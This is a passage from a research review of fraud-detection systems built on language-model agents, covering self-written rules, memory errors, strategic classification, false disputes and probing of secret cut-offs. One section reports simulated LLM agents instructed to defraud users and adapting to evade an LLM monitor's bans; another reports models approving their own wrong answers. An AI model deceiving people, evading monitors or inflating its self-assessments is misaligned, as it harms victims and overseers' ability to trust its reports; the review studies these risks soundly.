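[*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Tan and colleagues set *z* = 1, which gives about 84% confidence for a single rule. The lower bound on a rule's precision must exceed 1.15 times the decision agent's own precision. If the agent's precision is 40%, the threshold is 46%. A rule that flags 8 payments, 5 of them fraudulent, has a lower bound of 45% and fails, while a rule with the same share of fraud in 80 payments has a lower bound of 57% and passes. For a release rule, the upper bound on the share of fraud among the payments it would let through must be below the decision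 agent's precision.

In the main run, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the program made 9,789 checks and admitted 8 rules. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds don't formally correct for so many tests. Stricter values of *z* left 6 rules in force at the end instead of 11 and lowered recall by up to 2.6 percentage points, so the results don't depend heavily on the choice of *z*.

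*Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) divides the work similarly. A language model receives one prompt requesting 50 rules for catching fraud that an existing detector misses. A program then screens the rules and adds those that pass on top of the detector, which stays unchanged.

### Judging a rule that is already in force

SR-Fraud re-examines its escalation rules every week, even though a rule in force hides the outcomes of the payments it blocks. It retires a rule only if the upper Wilson bound on the rule's precision has fallen below the hurdle and the rule also fails the original test on older data. This keeps the system from dropping a good rule because of a few payments, but it also protects a rule that fitted last spring's fraud and no longer fits today's, because the old data still support it. With Sonnet 4.6, the system retired two rules in nine weeks. With Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's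 GPT-5.4, it retired none, and GPT-5.4's list grew from 5 rules to 25.

SR-Fraud judges a release rule by using settled level 3 payments as a stand-in for the blocked level 4 ones. Suppose small level 3 purchases from accounts more than a year old nearly always turn out to be legitimate. The program then treats level 4 purchases of the same kind as mostly legitimate too, and releases them. But something led the decision agent to rate those purchases 4, so they may well be riskier than the ones it rated 3.

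Tan and colleagues could check this estimate because the replay's blocks were hypothetical and the true outcomes of the level 4 payments were on file. When the program used those outcomes instead of the stand-in, it chose a slightly narrower release rule from the same family. The block rate rose from 6.08% to 6.55% and recall rose by 2.7 points, with about 75 more payments blocked and 22 more frauds caught. The stand-in had therefore somewhat underestimated fraud among blocked payments, and this error let fraud through instead of turning customers away.

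The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one benchmark of payments that earlier screening had already approved. Tan and colleagues do not claim the method reveals the outcome of any individual blocked payment.

### Free-text memory and the block rate

The same study tested a version without the checking program. It adapted Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent writes itself notes about its mistakes. Each week the model received the same kinds of evidence as SR-Fraud, including missed frauds and settled level 3 payments. It then rewrote a single document of lessons, which went straight into its instructions for later payments.

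| | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of payments blocked** | | | |
| Decision agent alone | 8.60% | 5.10% | 5.97% |
| With free-text memory | 41.44% | 32.24% | 14.80% |
| Full SR-Fraud | 6.44% | 4.59% | 6.08% |
| **Change from decision agent alone, in percentage points** | | | |
| Precision, free-text memory | −13.3 | −20.1 | −12.4 |
| Recall, free-text memory | +22.6 | +33.2 | +18.5 |
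| Precision, full SR-Fraud | +10.6 | +8.3 | +5.4 |
| Recall, full SR-Fraud | +4.8 | +4.5 | +7.3 |

Tan and colleagues publish precision and recall only as differences from CatBoost, a conventional model made of decision trees. The actual values can be calculated from the block rates, because precision times the number of blocked payments and recall times the 813 frauds both equal the number of frauds caught. This gives CatBoost about 32% on both measures. GPT-5.4's precision fell from about 20% to 7% with free-text memory; blocking payments at random would have given 5%. For each extra fraud it caught, it blocked about 28 more legitimate payments. In live use, the ratio would be worse, because the benchmark contains every confirmed fraud but only a sample of the legitimate payments.

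The study attributes the problem to broad, aggressive lessons that accumulated because nothing tested them. The evidence probably also encouraged such lessons, since it showed missed frauds directly but false blocks only indirectly.

The comparison is limited because Tan and colleagues deliberately chose the reflection prompt with the fewest safeguards, and a more careful prompt might do better. The block rates are also totals for the nine weeks, so they don't show whether blocking grew from week to week. And the memory may have raised Sonnet 4.6's scores without worsening its ranking of payments. When only level 5 led to a block, Sonnet with free-text memory blocked 4.34% of payments, with higher precision than the full system but recall about 10 points lower. GPT-5.4 still blocked 12.06% at that stricter setting, with precision of about 9%.

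### How much the self-written rules add

With Sonnet 4.6, the full SR-Fraud system stopped 19.3 percentage points more of the fraudulent money than the decision agent alone, at nearly the same block rate. Its advantage over ordinary retraining is less certain. SR-Fraud had 3.1 points higher precision and 3.7 points higher recall than a CatBoost model retrained every month and allowed to block the same number of payments, but both confidence intervals include zero.

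Most of Sonnet's improvement came from rules the system wrote from earlier data, before the nine weeks began. Keeping those first rules fixed lowered precision and recall by half a point or less, but the share of fraudulent money stopped fell 4.3 points. Weekly rewriting contributed more with the other two models.

The system's quickest reaction came from the language model reading users' recent transactions, not from rewriting rules. In week 8 a burst of 206 related low-value frauds hit the platform, and the model recognised it without having seen a labelled example. The decision agent's recall on these frauds was 38 points above CatBoost's, while monthly retraining gained only 9. That week's outcomes became available only after the replay had ended, so they could not have produced a new rule.

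The replay leaves out part of the feedback loop because SR-Fraud's decisions did not alter the stream of payments. A payment it would have blocked still appears the next time the agent reads that user's history. In live use, blocks would change both what the agent reads and what it learns from. The agent depends heavily on the user's history. Among users with at least three earlier payments, it blocked 4.5% of payments when it saw the right history and 60.6% when Tan and colleagues substituted that of another user chosen at random. The data are also private, and Coinbase does not disclose how it sampled legitimate payments or which payments reach the agent, so outsiders can't work out the system's precision or block rate in production.

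The study tested newer models only as decision agents, without learned rules or memory. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 11 points lower than Sonnet 4.6 on precision and 22 points lower on recall. Claude Opus 5 was also worse than Opus 4.5 on both measures, mainly precision. GPT-5.6 scored about 11 points higher than GPT-5.4 on precision but 21 points lower on recall, so it missed far more fraud. An operator that switches to a newer model can't assume that the old cut-off will still work. The tests didn't measure whether the newer models would write more careful lessons.

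### Learning from analysts instead of outcomes

*SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that investigates suspicious cases for fraud analysts at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. The model looks up company terms, past cases and common innocent explanations in a knowledge base, lists the risk factors, checks its draft against the file and classifies the case as benign or malicious. An analyst then reviews the case alongside the model's analysis. The analysts' corrections become training data for the next version, which creates a loop similar to a monitoring agent's, although SHERLOCK is not strictly a monitoring agent because it works through a human reviewer.

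In a live test, JD.com sent 80% of cases to SHERLOCK and the rest to an older system that explained its scores with templates. Average review time fell from 15.2 minutes per case to 3.1, and the number of cases reviewed each day rose from 945 to 4,600, so total review time stayed at about 240 hours a day. The Expert Acceptance Rate (EAR) was 82% for SHERLOCK and 31% for the older system.

EAR, as its name suggests, is the share of the system's analyses that analysts accept, and they were probably judging the explanation as much as the verdict. In the live test they accepted only 31% of the older system's output, yet that system did slightly better than SHERLOCK on a separate set of 1,000 cases where senior analysts had decided the correct verdicts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88 against SHERLOCK's 0.86, and it wrongly flagged 4% of benign cases against SHERLOCK's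 10%.

SHERLOCK also retrains when the seven-day average of EAR drops by 5% from its stable level. This happened twice in 90 days. EAR recovered to 86% after the first retraining and 87% after the second, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the system had adapted to new fraud tactics.

Agreement is weaker evidence than an outcome such as a chargeback, which doesn't depend on how convincing the model's explanation was. The model and the analyst can be wrong together because they look at the same file, and the analyst sees the model's argument first and spends about three minutes on the case. In one of the study's examples, a customer bought nine pairs of trousers in several sizes within three days. The model and the experts agree that the mixed sizes suggest the customer isn't buying for personal use. If some of these customers were shopping for a large family, analysts would accept the mistake,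 EAR would stay high and no retraining would start.

Analysts can also catch errors that chargebacks never reveal. When 20 orders from one restaurant shared an internet address, an off-the-shelf language model flagged them as an automated attack. JD.com's experts knew that orders from a campus or an office building look the same. Such corrections are most informative when the analyst judges the case before seeing the model's answer, as in randomised audits carried out before automation.

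*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes an agent that audits waybills, the documents that accompany shipments. Human auditors still review every case, so the agent's decisions don't determine which cases get a label, but the auditors may rely on its answers.

JD.com's staff can also add a new fraud tactic or business practice to the knowledge base, and the change takes effect almost immediately. This helps during an attack, but outcomes still arrive no faster. With a 120-day limit on disputes, an agent that updates weekly can change 17 times before the last chargebacks from the first week come in. An operator could also retrain a classifier weekly, but would need a batch of labelled cases each time, while an agent can change its behaviour after reading one case.

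### How mistakes build up in an agent's memory

Researchers have mostly studied memory errors in tasks with known answers, such as puzzles, simulated household chores and simulated shopping. Their experiments show how errors can build up, but not how often this happens in fraud detection.

The simplest feedback loop comes from copying. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that an agent shown the record of a similar past case tends to repeat what it did then. If the record contains a mistake, the agent is likely to repeat it and store the result as another example. One agent answered questions about hospital records using GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. It was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed memory, 13.0% when it stored everything it did, and 38.9% when it stored only correct answers. The effect was much smaller for an agent that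 identified network attacks, the task closest to fraud detection, which was right 60.3%, 60.0% and 63.3% of the time under the same three conditions.

Mistakes can also return after someone deletes them. Suppose an agent notes that payments from long-dormant accounts are fraudulent, blocks 50 of them and records them as fraud. An engineer finds the note and removes it. The next time the agent summarises its cases, it finds 50 blocked payments from dormant accounts and writes the note again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. In most of the six settings they examined, rules derived from work done under a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves. This is only an association, since hard tasks could produce both the earlier suspect rules and the later ones.

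The same study tested this more directly by comparing agents that wrote a summary of relevant past cases for each new task and then discarded it with agents that kept their summaries for reuse. On household chores, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its summaries and 26.7% when it kept them. The difference was much smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded 96.0% and 92.7% of the time, respectively. Discarding summaries does not completely remove the influence of old errors, because the records of past actions remain.

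Even correct records can produce a bad memory if a model keeps rewriting it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 abstract grid puzzles it could solve without any memory. The model updated its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solution available every time. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19.

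Each rewrite can drop the conditions under which a lesson holds. A fraud agent's rule might begin as "new device, overseas address and an account opened this week" and end as "overseas address". *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports a preliminary study in which broad lessons did more harm than specific ones on tasks other than those that produced them.

More capable models show the pattern too, though memory doesn't always leave them worse off. Zhang and colleagues gave agents full control over their own notes on a larger set of puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above where it started. In other tests, keeping the original cases worked about as well as the methods that distil them into lessons.

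Agents do not necessarily get better at writing rules with practice, either. *When Rules Learn* (2026) studied agents that wrote their own rules for finding relevant legal cases. The agents produced a mixture of useful and useless rules at every stage, with no steady improvement. If fraud agents behave the same way, the quality of a system's rules will depend mostly on the test used to choose which ones to keep.

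### Reviewers that share the model's errors

When no outcome is available, an agent may grade its own work before storing it. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models approve their own wrong answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of them, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%.

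A short formula shows how this feeds back. Let *m* be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate is *e* = *e*₀ + κ*m*, where *e*₀ is its error rate with a clean memory and κ measures how strongly bad memories mislead it. Wrong answers enter the trusted memory with probability *a* and right ones with probability *b*. The share of wrong answers among new entries is then:

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

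The memory settles where this share equals *m*. Suppose the agent errs 20% of the time with a clean memory and approves 41% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. If bad memories had no influence, 10% of its trusted memories would be wrong. With κ = 0.38, the value that Asadolahi and colleagues measured on a database task, 13% would be wrong. At these values the feedback makes the memory moderately worse and then stops, but a large enough κ could fill the memory with errors.

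Adding a second model as reviewer helps only if it errs on different cases from the first. Asadolahi and colleagues tested this by having several reviewers correct the grades in Claude Haiku 4.5's memory. The grades initially had a 0.22 correlation with the truth. GPT-5.4's reviews raised it to 0.32, and averaging three OpenAI models' reviews raised it to 0.27. Checking the answers against retrieved documents raised it to 0.81. Although the OpenAI models came from a different company, they still tended to overrate the same wrong answers, and averaging their reviews didn't remove the mistakes they shared.

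A second language model that rereads the file on a blocked payment is in a similar position, because it has the same facts and probably many of the same assumptions. A call to the cardholder would add new information. SR-Fraud has independent evidence for its blocking rules, because the program tests them against chargebacks. The evidence for its release rules is less independent, because the stand-in depends on how the decision agent itself divided payments into levels 3 and 4.

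An agent that grades its own memories can still do better than one with no memory. On the database task, the agent got 54.0% of queries right with a self-graded memory and 52.4% without one. Lowering the grades of memories that a separate check had flagged as probably wrong raised accuracy to 56.9%.

### Deleting the instructions an agent ignores

Operators also steer agents with a file of standing instructions, which the agent loads at the start of every session. People or other models add to the file after reading records of past sessions. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) analyses what can be learned from these records. The records show whether the agent followed an instruction in the file and can show whether following it did harm, but they reveal a missing instruction only when its absence causes a noticeable failure. A fraud team would see chargebacks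 if the file lacked an instruction to block something, but would usually see no sign that it lacked an instruction to stop blocking something.

Liu and colleagues prove that shortening the file by deleting the instructions the agent ignores can remove the helpful ones and keep the harmful ones. Suppose one instruction tells the agent to contact the customer before blocking a large first purchase. The agent follows it three times in ten, saving the company $20 each time. Another tells it to treat all prepaid cards as suspicious. The agent follows this one nine times in ten, costing the company $1 each time. Deleting the instruction the agent ignores more often removes the valuable one. More records only make this outcome more certain, because they give a more precise measure of how often the agent follows each instruction but no information about its value. The curator needs to measure what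 the company gains or loses when the agent follows each instruction, which for a blocked purchase requires knowing the censored outcome.

Keeping every instruction also has a drawback, because models can follow fewer of the relevant ones when too many are loaded. In a test on writing tasks, Liu and colleagues drew on a pool of 3,200 instructions, most of which did not apply to any given task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both did best with 200 loaded, following an average of 5.0 and 23.8 relevant instructions respectively. With all 3,200 loaded, they followed 0.6 and 4.0. SR-Fraud avoids this problem because an ordinary program applies its rules, so it can enforce 25 of them as reliably as 5. An agent that relies on a free-text memory is still exposed to the problem as that memory grows.

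### Use in live systems

The two detailed accounts of use in fraud work come from the companies that built the systems. JD.com ran SHERLOCK on live cases and followed it for 90 days. Tan and colleagues write that in production at Coinbase, a human analyst reviews disputes, and a person can optionally check each rule change before it takes effect. The company doesn't disclose what share of its payments the system handles.

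*Trace2Policy* gives a language model a smaller role in daily decisions. Its waybill system ran for 22 days on 1,193 lines of Python code that the developers had distilled from experts' past decisions. The language model was available as a fallback but made none of the live decisions. *Trace2Policy* reports that accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when the developers tested this fallback on 13% to 20% of cases.

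Research prototypes already go further. *SAGE* (2026) presents a group of agents that choose a fraud detector's algorithm, design its features and edit its code without human intervention. Coinbase is a cryptocurrency exchange and JD.com is a retailer, so their experience is at best a rough guide to banks. Neither account shows how many banks let an agent change its own rules.

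## What do fraudsters learn from being approved, blocked or investigated?

Fraudsters can learn from every decision, while the operator learns the outcomes of only some. Someone whose payment is blocked still learns something about the system, and a thief whose payment is approved knows at once that it got through, often weeks before any chargeback arrives. Adversarial drift begins when fraudsters act on what they have learned.

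### Narrowing down a secret cut-off

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 and approves those who reach a secret cut-off, which could be any whole number from 1 to 100. If someone with a score of 50 gets a loan, the cut-off is at most 50. If the lender then refuses someone with a score of 25, the cut-off is between 26 and 50. Those two decisions cut the possibilities from 100 to 25, and seven applications with well-chosen scores are always enough to find the exact cut-off. This is the best case for the person probing, because it assumes they know their score and can choose it. Real applicants see the facts they submit but not their score, which a model may calculate from hundreds of those facts.

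Noise slows the search. If the lender reversed each decision with probability *q*, one answer would carry at most this many bits of information:

1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

Finding which of 100 possible cut-offs a lender uses takes 6.6 bits of information, or seven answers if every answer is reliable. If the lender reverses 10% of its decisions (*q* = 10%), each answer gives only 0.53 bits, so the search takes at least about 13 answers. At *q* = 25%, it takes at least about 35. This protection would be expensive, because reversing one decision in ten means refusing a tenth of the applicants the lender meant to approve.

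Delaying decisions hinders fraudsters who need the result of one attempt to plan the next. If each decision takes three days, seven attempts take three weeks, and a lender that changes its cut-off every week makes the early results useless. Card payments leave little room for delay because shoppers expect an answer within seconds.

Fraudsters also learn less from less detailed answers. An eBay buyer who sees only "declined" can't tell whether the issuing bank or one of eBay's two checks refused the payment, although an approval shows that the payment passed all three. A lender that discloses scores, or that must by law give reasons for a refusal, reveals far more than one that answers only yes or no.

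*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models money launderers who study which transfers the authorities have frozen. The launderers take the lowest risk score among those transfers as their estimate of the threshold for freezing, then restructure later transfers at some cost to themselves. The simulation used 1.4 million artificial transactions and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds. On the first test day, this area was 0.47 when nobody adapted and 0.41 when launderers adapted to a fixed threshold. The model favors the launderers by assuming they know the scores of the frozen transfers.

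A suspect who doesn't notice an investigation learns nothing from it until investigators freeze the account. The freeze also deprives investigators of information, because they can no longer watch money move through the account and use those movements to judge the accounts around it. In another of Ni and colleagues' simulations, immediately freezing every suspicious transfer stopped 49% of the illicit value. A policy that waited longer before freezing well-connected accounts stopped 79%, although it took an average of 2.1 days to detect a case instead of 1.2.

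### Strategic classification

The standard theory of how people respond to a decision rule is *strategic classification*. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game in which the decision-maker moves first by publishing a rule *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features *x* then chooses which features *y* to present, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), in order to maximise:

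*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

People gain 2 from being accepted instead of rejected, so they change their features only if they lose less than 2 by making the change. The decision-maker wants to give each person the decision that their original features deserved.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone with a score of at least 50 is qualified, but the decision-maker does best by publishing a cut-off of 52. Suppose scores are whole numbers and raising one takes enough effort that nobody goes up by more than two points. With a cut-off of 50, applicants at 48 and 49 raise their scores to 50 and get loans they won't repay. With a cut-off of 52, applicants at 50 and 51 raise their scores to 52 and get loans, while the applicant at 49 would need three points and gives up. Every decision is then correct, but the applicants at 50 and 51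 have to put effort into raising their scores even though they were already qualified.

A lender that simply retrains can reach the same rule, but it makes bad loans along the way. Suppose there is one applicant at each true score in every round, and the lender accepts a score only if at least 90% of the people presenting it repay. With a cut-off of 50, three people present a score of 50 and two default. The lender raises the cut-off to 51, where one of three defaults, and then to 52, where nobody does. It could have avoided those three bad loans by anticipating how applicants would respond, and each round of lending might take a year or more. If applicants meanwhile find an easier way to raise their scores, the lender has to adjust the cut-off again.

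Anticipating how people will respond to a classifier requires knowing how much they give up by changing their features. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a learning algorithm that has no access to this information, which can differ from person to person, or to anyone's true features. It compares the algorithm's average loss with that of the best fixed rule, allowing for how people would have responded to that rule. Hardt and colleagues used spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador to test how much wrong assumptions about what people give up matter. They reasoned, for instance, that a spammer loses money by removing a link to malware, because the link is the point of the message. Their method beat a standard classifier even when the assumptions were substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming.

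*Gaming* means seeking an unintended advantage without breaking the rules. Hardt and colleagues imagine parents who fill an attic with unread books because a school's admissions model counts the books at home. They assume that changing the features a model uses never changes what the person deserves. That is right for a thief, whose payment is fraudulent whatever it looks like, but it can be wrong for a borrower. An applicant who raises their score from 48 to 50 by paying off a debt may now be a good risk, but a lender that has raised its cut-off to 52 to guard against gaming will reject them.

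### Hidden and random rules

Lenders and payment companies usually keep their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is unreliable because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a campaign in Germany that collected people's credit data to reconstruct the credit bureau SCHUFA's secret formula. The paper defines the *price of opacity* as the decision-maker's error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real one.

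In the lending example, suppose the cut-off is 52 but applicants believe it is 51. The applicant at 50 moves up to 51 and the one at 51 stays put, and the lender refuses both, although both would have repaid. The estimate is wrong about only one score, but it leads to two wrong decisions. Ghalme and colleagues prove that small errors in people's estimates can lead to larger errors in decisions in this way. In their experiments on a large set of loan requests, keeping the cut-off secret could add many errors. Applicants with few social connections suffered most because they had fewer outcomes to learn from. Secrecy can also reduce errors. If the lender had naively set its cut-off at 50 and applicants believed it was 52, the applicants at 48 and 49 would not have tried to reach it.

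This argument for openness is much weaker for payments. A qualified borrower may have to adjust to a lender's rule, but honest cardholders rarely change how they shop to avoid being flagged by a fraud model. Hiding the rule therefore does them little harm, and publishing it would help thieves.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study a rule that keeps changing in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* They assume that people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. In the worst cases, hiding the rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, because people keep responding to rules that no longer apply. In other cases, the multiplier is the number of different starting points from which people can end up looking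 the same. These results assume that the decision-maker sees the true outcome after every decision, including refusals, so they don't cover selective labels.

A decision-maker can also publish several rules and choose one at random for each case. Someone who can manage to satisfy only one of two rules then succeeds half the time, and may decide it isn't worth the effort. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) gives an artificial example in which the best single rule is wrong 43% of the time, while choosing randomly between two rules is wrong 34% of the time. On three real data sets, choosing randomly between two decision trees worked better than the best single tree when gaming the rules was neither very easy nor very hard.

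Geary and Gouk also compared randomising with keeping a fixed rule secret. The secret rule could do better as long as each person acted alone, but it lost its advantage once people pooled a small number of observations. Pooling didn't defeat the random mixture, because past decisions don't reveal which rule the system will draw next. However, their model gives each person only one decision, and a thief who can try again gets another draw. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers partial disclosure, in which the decision-maker gives everyone the same truthful but incomplete information about the rule.

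### Colluding language-model agents

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, simulated fraudsters who pool what they learn. The social network in the simulation had 110 language-model agents, 10 of which were instructed to trick the others into sending money. In one test with DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, malicious agents that could share information privately defrauded 41% of the ordinary users, compared with 17% for those that couldn't.

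Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, monitored the agents' public posts and comments and banned agents it rated too risky. In a test of adaptation, five rounds of bans each removed 20% of the malicious agents. After each round, the survivors saw what the banned agents had posted and adjusted their behaviour. The monitor's recall fell from about 90% to about 75%, and it banned none of the 100 ordinary users.

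With only 10 malicious agents, a fall of 15 percentage points amounts to one or two agents, and Ren and colleagues give no margin of error. The bans could also have lowered recall without any learning, because a monitor that removes the most obvious fraudsters first leaves those who are harder to spot. Separating the two effects would require a comparison run in which the survivors learned nothing from the bans. In the study's main test of the monitor, recall was 74.5%, almost the same as after five rounds of adaptation. A simulation of this size can show that agents are able to use bans as feedback and that detection may suffer when they do, but not how quickly criminals adapt to a bank.

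### False disputes

Fraudsters can also corrupt the labels themselves. In *first-party fraud*, a cardholder makes a genuine purchase and then falsely disputes it to get the money back. Dhama (2026), in *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy*, analyses this as a game between the cardholder and the bank that issued the card. The cardholder's expected gain from a false dispute is:

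gain = α*a* − *c* − β*p*

Here *a* is the price of the purchase, α is the chance of a refund, *c* is the cost of filing, β is the chance that the bank detects the lie, and *p* is the penalty. People don't always choose what pays best, so Dhama sets the share of purchases they falsely dispute at 1/(1 + e^(−gain/*T*)), where a larger *T* means behaviour depends less on the gain. In equilibrium, cardholders respond to the bank's detection rate, the bank responds to their disputes, and neither has a reason to change.

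Dhama gives an example with invented figures: a $200 purchase, an 85% chance of a refund, a filing cost of $5, a penalty of $2,000 and *T* = 50. Cardholders who are open to lying dispute 6.3% of their legitimate purchases if the bank detects 15% of false disputes, and 92.4% if it detects only 2%. Both outcomes can be equilibria if false disputes contaminate the bank's training data and so weaken its detection.

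If detection fell in a straight line from 15% to 2% as false disputes rose, the tipping point between the two would be at about 53%. Below that, the rate would drift back to 6.3%, and above it the rate would climb to 92.4%. With these figures, removing the $5 filing cost would raise the lower rate only to 7.3%. It would not tip the system into the worse state, which Dhama warns could happen if disputes became easier, for example with a one-click button in a banking app. The gain from lying would have to rise by about $24 before the lower equilibrium disappeared.

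Tipping also requires detection to get worse as false disputes become more common. A bank could instead become more suspicious of disputes, as Dhama's own formula for the bank's best policy implies. That would push the rate of false disputes back down and leave only one equilibrium.

A model trained on false disputes learns to treat ordinary purchases as fraud. Suppose a shop makes 1,000 sales, of which 10 are to thieves and 100 are to cardholders who might falsely dispute a charge. At the lower rate of false disputes, the records show about 16 frauds, and at the higher rate about 102. The shop's apparent fraud rate rises from 1.6% to 10.2% even though thieves are no more active, so the next model is more likely to block honest customers. Those blocks prevent the legitimate sales whose records would have corrected the mistake. A language-model agent that tests its rules against chargebacks,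 as SR-Fraud does, could approve a bad rule for the same reason, unless someone reviews the disputes first.

A bank that knows how common false disputes are can adjust its labels for them. But by Dhama's figures, it would need about 280 times as many records at the higher rate as at the lower one to get an equally precise estimate. Its estimate of how common false disputes are may also be wrong if it relies on past audits, because a new fraud model or an easier dispute process changes how many people lie.

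### Planted cases with true labels

Fraudsters who can't falsify outcomes may still be able to influence which cases a system learns from. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives a stream of cases, some planted by an adversary. For each case, the learner either predicts the outcome or abstains. It is penalized for any wrong prediction and for abstaining on a genuine case, but not for abstaining on a planted one. It never finds out which cases were planted.

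Over *T* cases, the learner can choose any α from 0 up to (but not including) 1 and keep its errors to the order of:

mistakes: *T*^α  needless abstentions: *d* × *T*^(1−α)

The VC dimension, *d*, measures how complicated the possible rules are, and is 1 for a single cut-off. With a million cases and a single cut-off, the learner could make roughly 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 needless abstentions, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 needless abstentions, ignoring constant factors. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better on both counts. They also show that a learner can achieve essentially the same trade-off with *censored feedback*, where abstaining hides the outcome, much as a block does.

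The positive result is of limited use for fraud. It assumes an adversary that chooses its planted cases in advance and so can't learn from the system's decisions. For an adversary that does learn, the guarantee for linear rules with *p* features and *T* cases includes an extra term of order *p*⁵(log *T*)⁵. With ten features and a million cases, that term is far larger than the number of cases. The theorem also assumes that every label is true, which false disputes violate, and that the learner sees the outcome whenever it makes a prediction. A payment system that predicts fraud usually blocks the payment, so it doesn't see the outcome.

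The limit on any learner's performance is more relevant, because an adversary that reacts to decisions is at least as hard to handle as one that doesn't. An operator that guards against planted cases will inconvenience some honest customers, even if nobody lies about outcomes.

### Banks that understate their suspicions

Banks have their own reasons to distort the data. Ni and colleagues consider a group of banks that build a shared model for detecting money laundering. Each bank trains a model on its own records and sends in the model's parameters, so no customer data leave the bank. Every member benefits from better detection, but a bank that reports suspicions has to help with the resulting investigations, and it may reveal information to competitors or lose customers who dislike delays and frozen accounts. Each bank is therefore tempted to understate its suspicions, and doing so distorts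 the shared model.

Ni and colleagues prove that voluntary sharing can be worse for society than no sharing when banks compete hard enough for customers. The result depends heavily on its assumptions, including that intense competition makes the banks' reports almost uninformative. Despite the paper's title, compulsory sharing was no worse than no sharing in their simulations, achieving 56% of the best possible welfare compared with 54%.

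A separate test on the artificial transactions also produced a milder result than the theorem. Banks missed 21.9% of the laundering when working alone, 10.4% when they shared their models honestly, and 19.8% when they shared models with the parameters scaled down by a fifth to imitate underreporting. Banks that shared honestly also wrongly flagged 5.7% of legitimate transfers, about twice the rate of banks working alone.

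The proposed remedy is to give each bank credit for accurate forecasts once it is known whether a transfer was laundering. The credit is 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for laundering and 0 otherwise. A bank that believes a transfer has a 60% chance of being illicit earns an average of 0.76 if it reports 60%, but 0.746 if it reports 48%. In the simulations, this scheme achieved 87% of the best possible welfare.

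The scheme works only if the chance of learning the truth doesn't depend on the bank's own report. Ni and colleagues argue that audits, subpoenas and defaults reveal cases independently of what the bank reports. But the condition fails if investigators look into a transfer only because a bank flagged it. A bank that stays silent about a suspicious customer may then never have its forecast checked.

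### How much of the change is adaptation?

Fraud can look different after an operator changes its model even if no fraudster has learned anything. Suppose thieves attempt 80 frauds of one kind and 20 of another every month, and all of them get through. A new model then blocks 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Chargebacks fall from 80 to 8 for the first kind and from 20 to 18 for the second, so the second kind's share rises from 20% to 69%. Someone looking only at chargebacks might wrongly conclude that the thieves had switched methods.

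A model's performance can also decline for other reasons. When an operator picks the model that scored best in a test, that score is partly luck, so the model will probably do somewhat worse in use. Retraining a model on only the payments that weren't blocked can also degrade it, as the payments company Stripe found. Holiday shopping, expansion into a new country or a large theft of card numbers can lower performance by changing the mix of payments.

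These explanations also fit the evidence from live systems described earlier. Lu and colleagues attribute the two dips in SHERLOCK's acceptance rate to new fraud tactics, and Coinbase saw a burst of related frauds, but neither case shows that fraudsters were reacting to the system's earlier decisions. Neither can therefore be used to estimate how fast fraudsters adapt. They have an obvious reason to learn from blocks, but that doesn't show how much of the observed change comes from learning.

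An operator can rule out some alternative explanations because it records the features of blocked payments. In the example with two kinds of fraud, the attempts would look the same before and after the new model, which would show that only the blocking had changed. The operator could also introduce a new model for some merchants before others. A theft of card numbers should affect both groups, while adaptation should appear first where the model changed. This comparison is harder to interpret if thieves move to the merchants that still use the old model, since fraud would then change in both groups.

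## What can be learned by overriding some decisions at random?

A log of blocked payments shows what people attempted, but not which attempts were fraudulent. To find out, an operator can use *random pass-through*, in which it lets a known random fraction of would-be blocks proceed and observes the outcomes. The operator accepts some fraud so that it can estimate how often its blocks are mistaken.

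### Why a retrained model looked worse at Stripe

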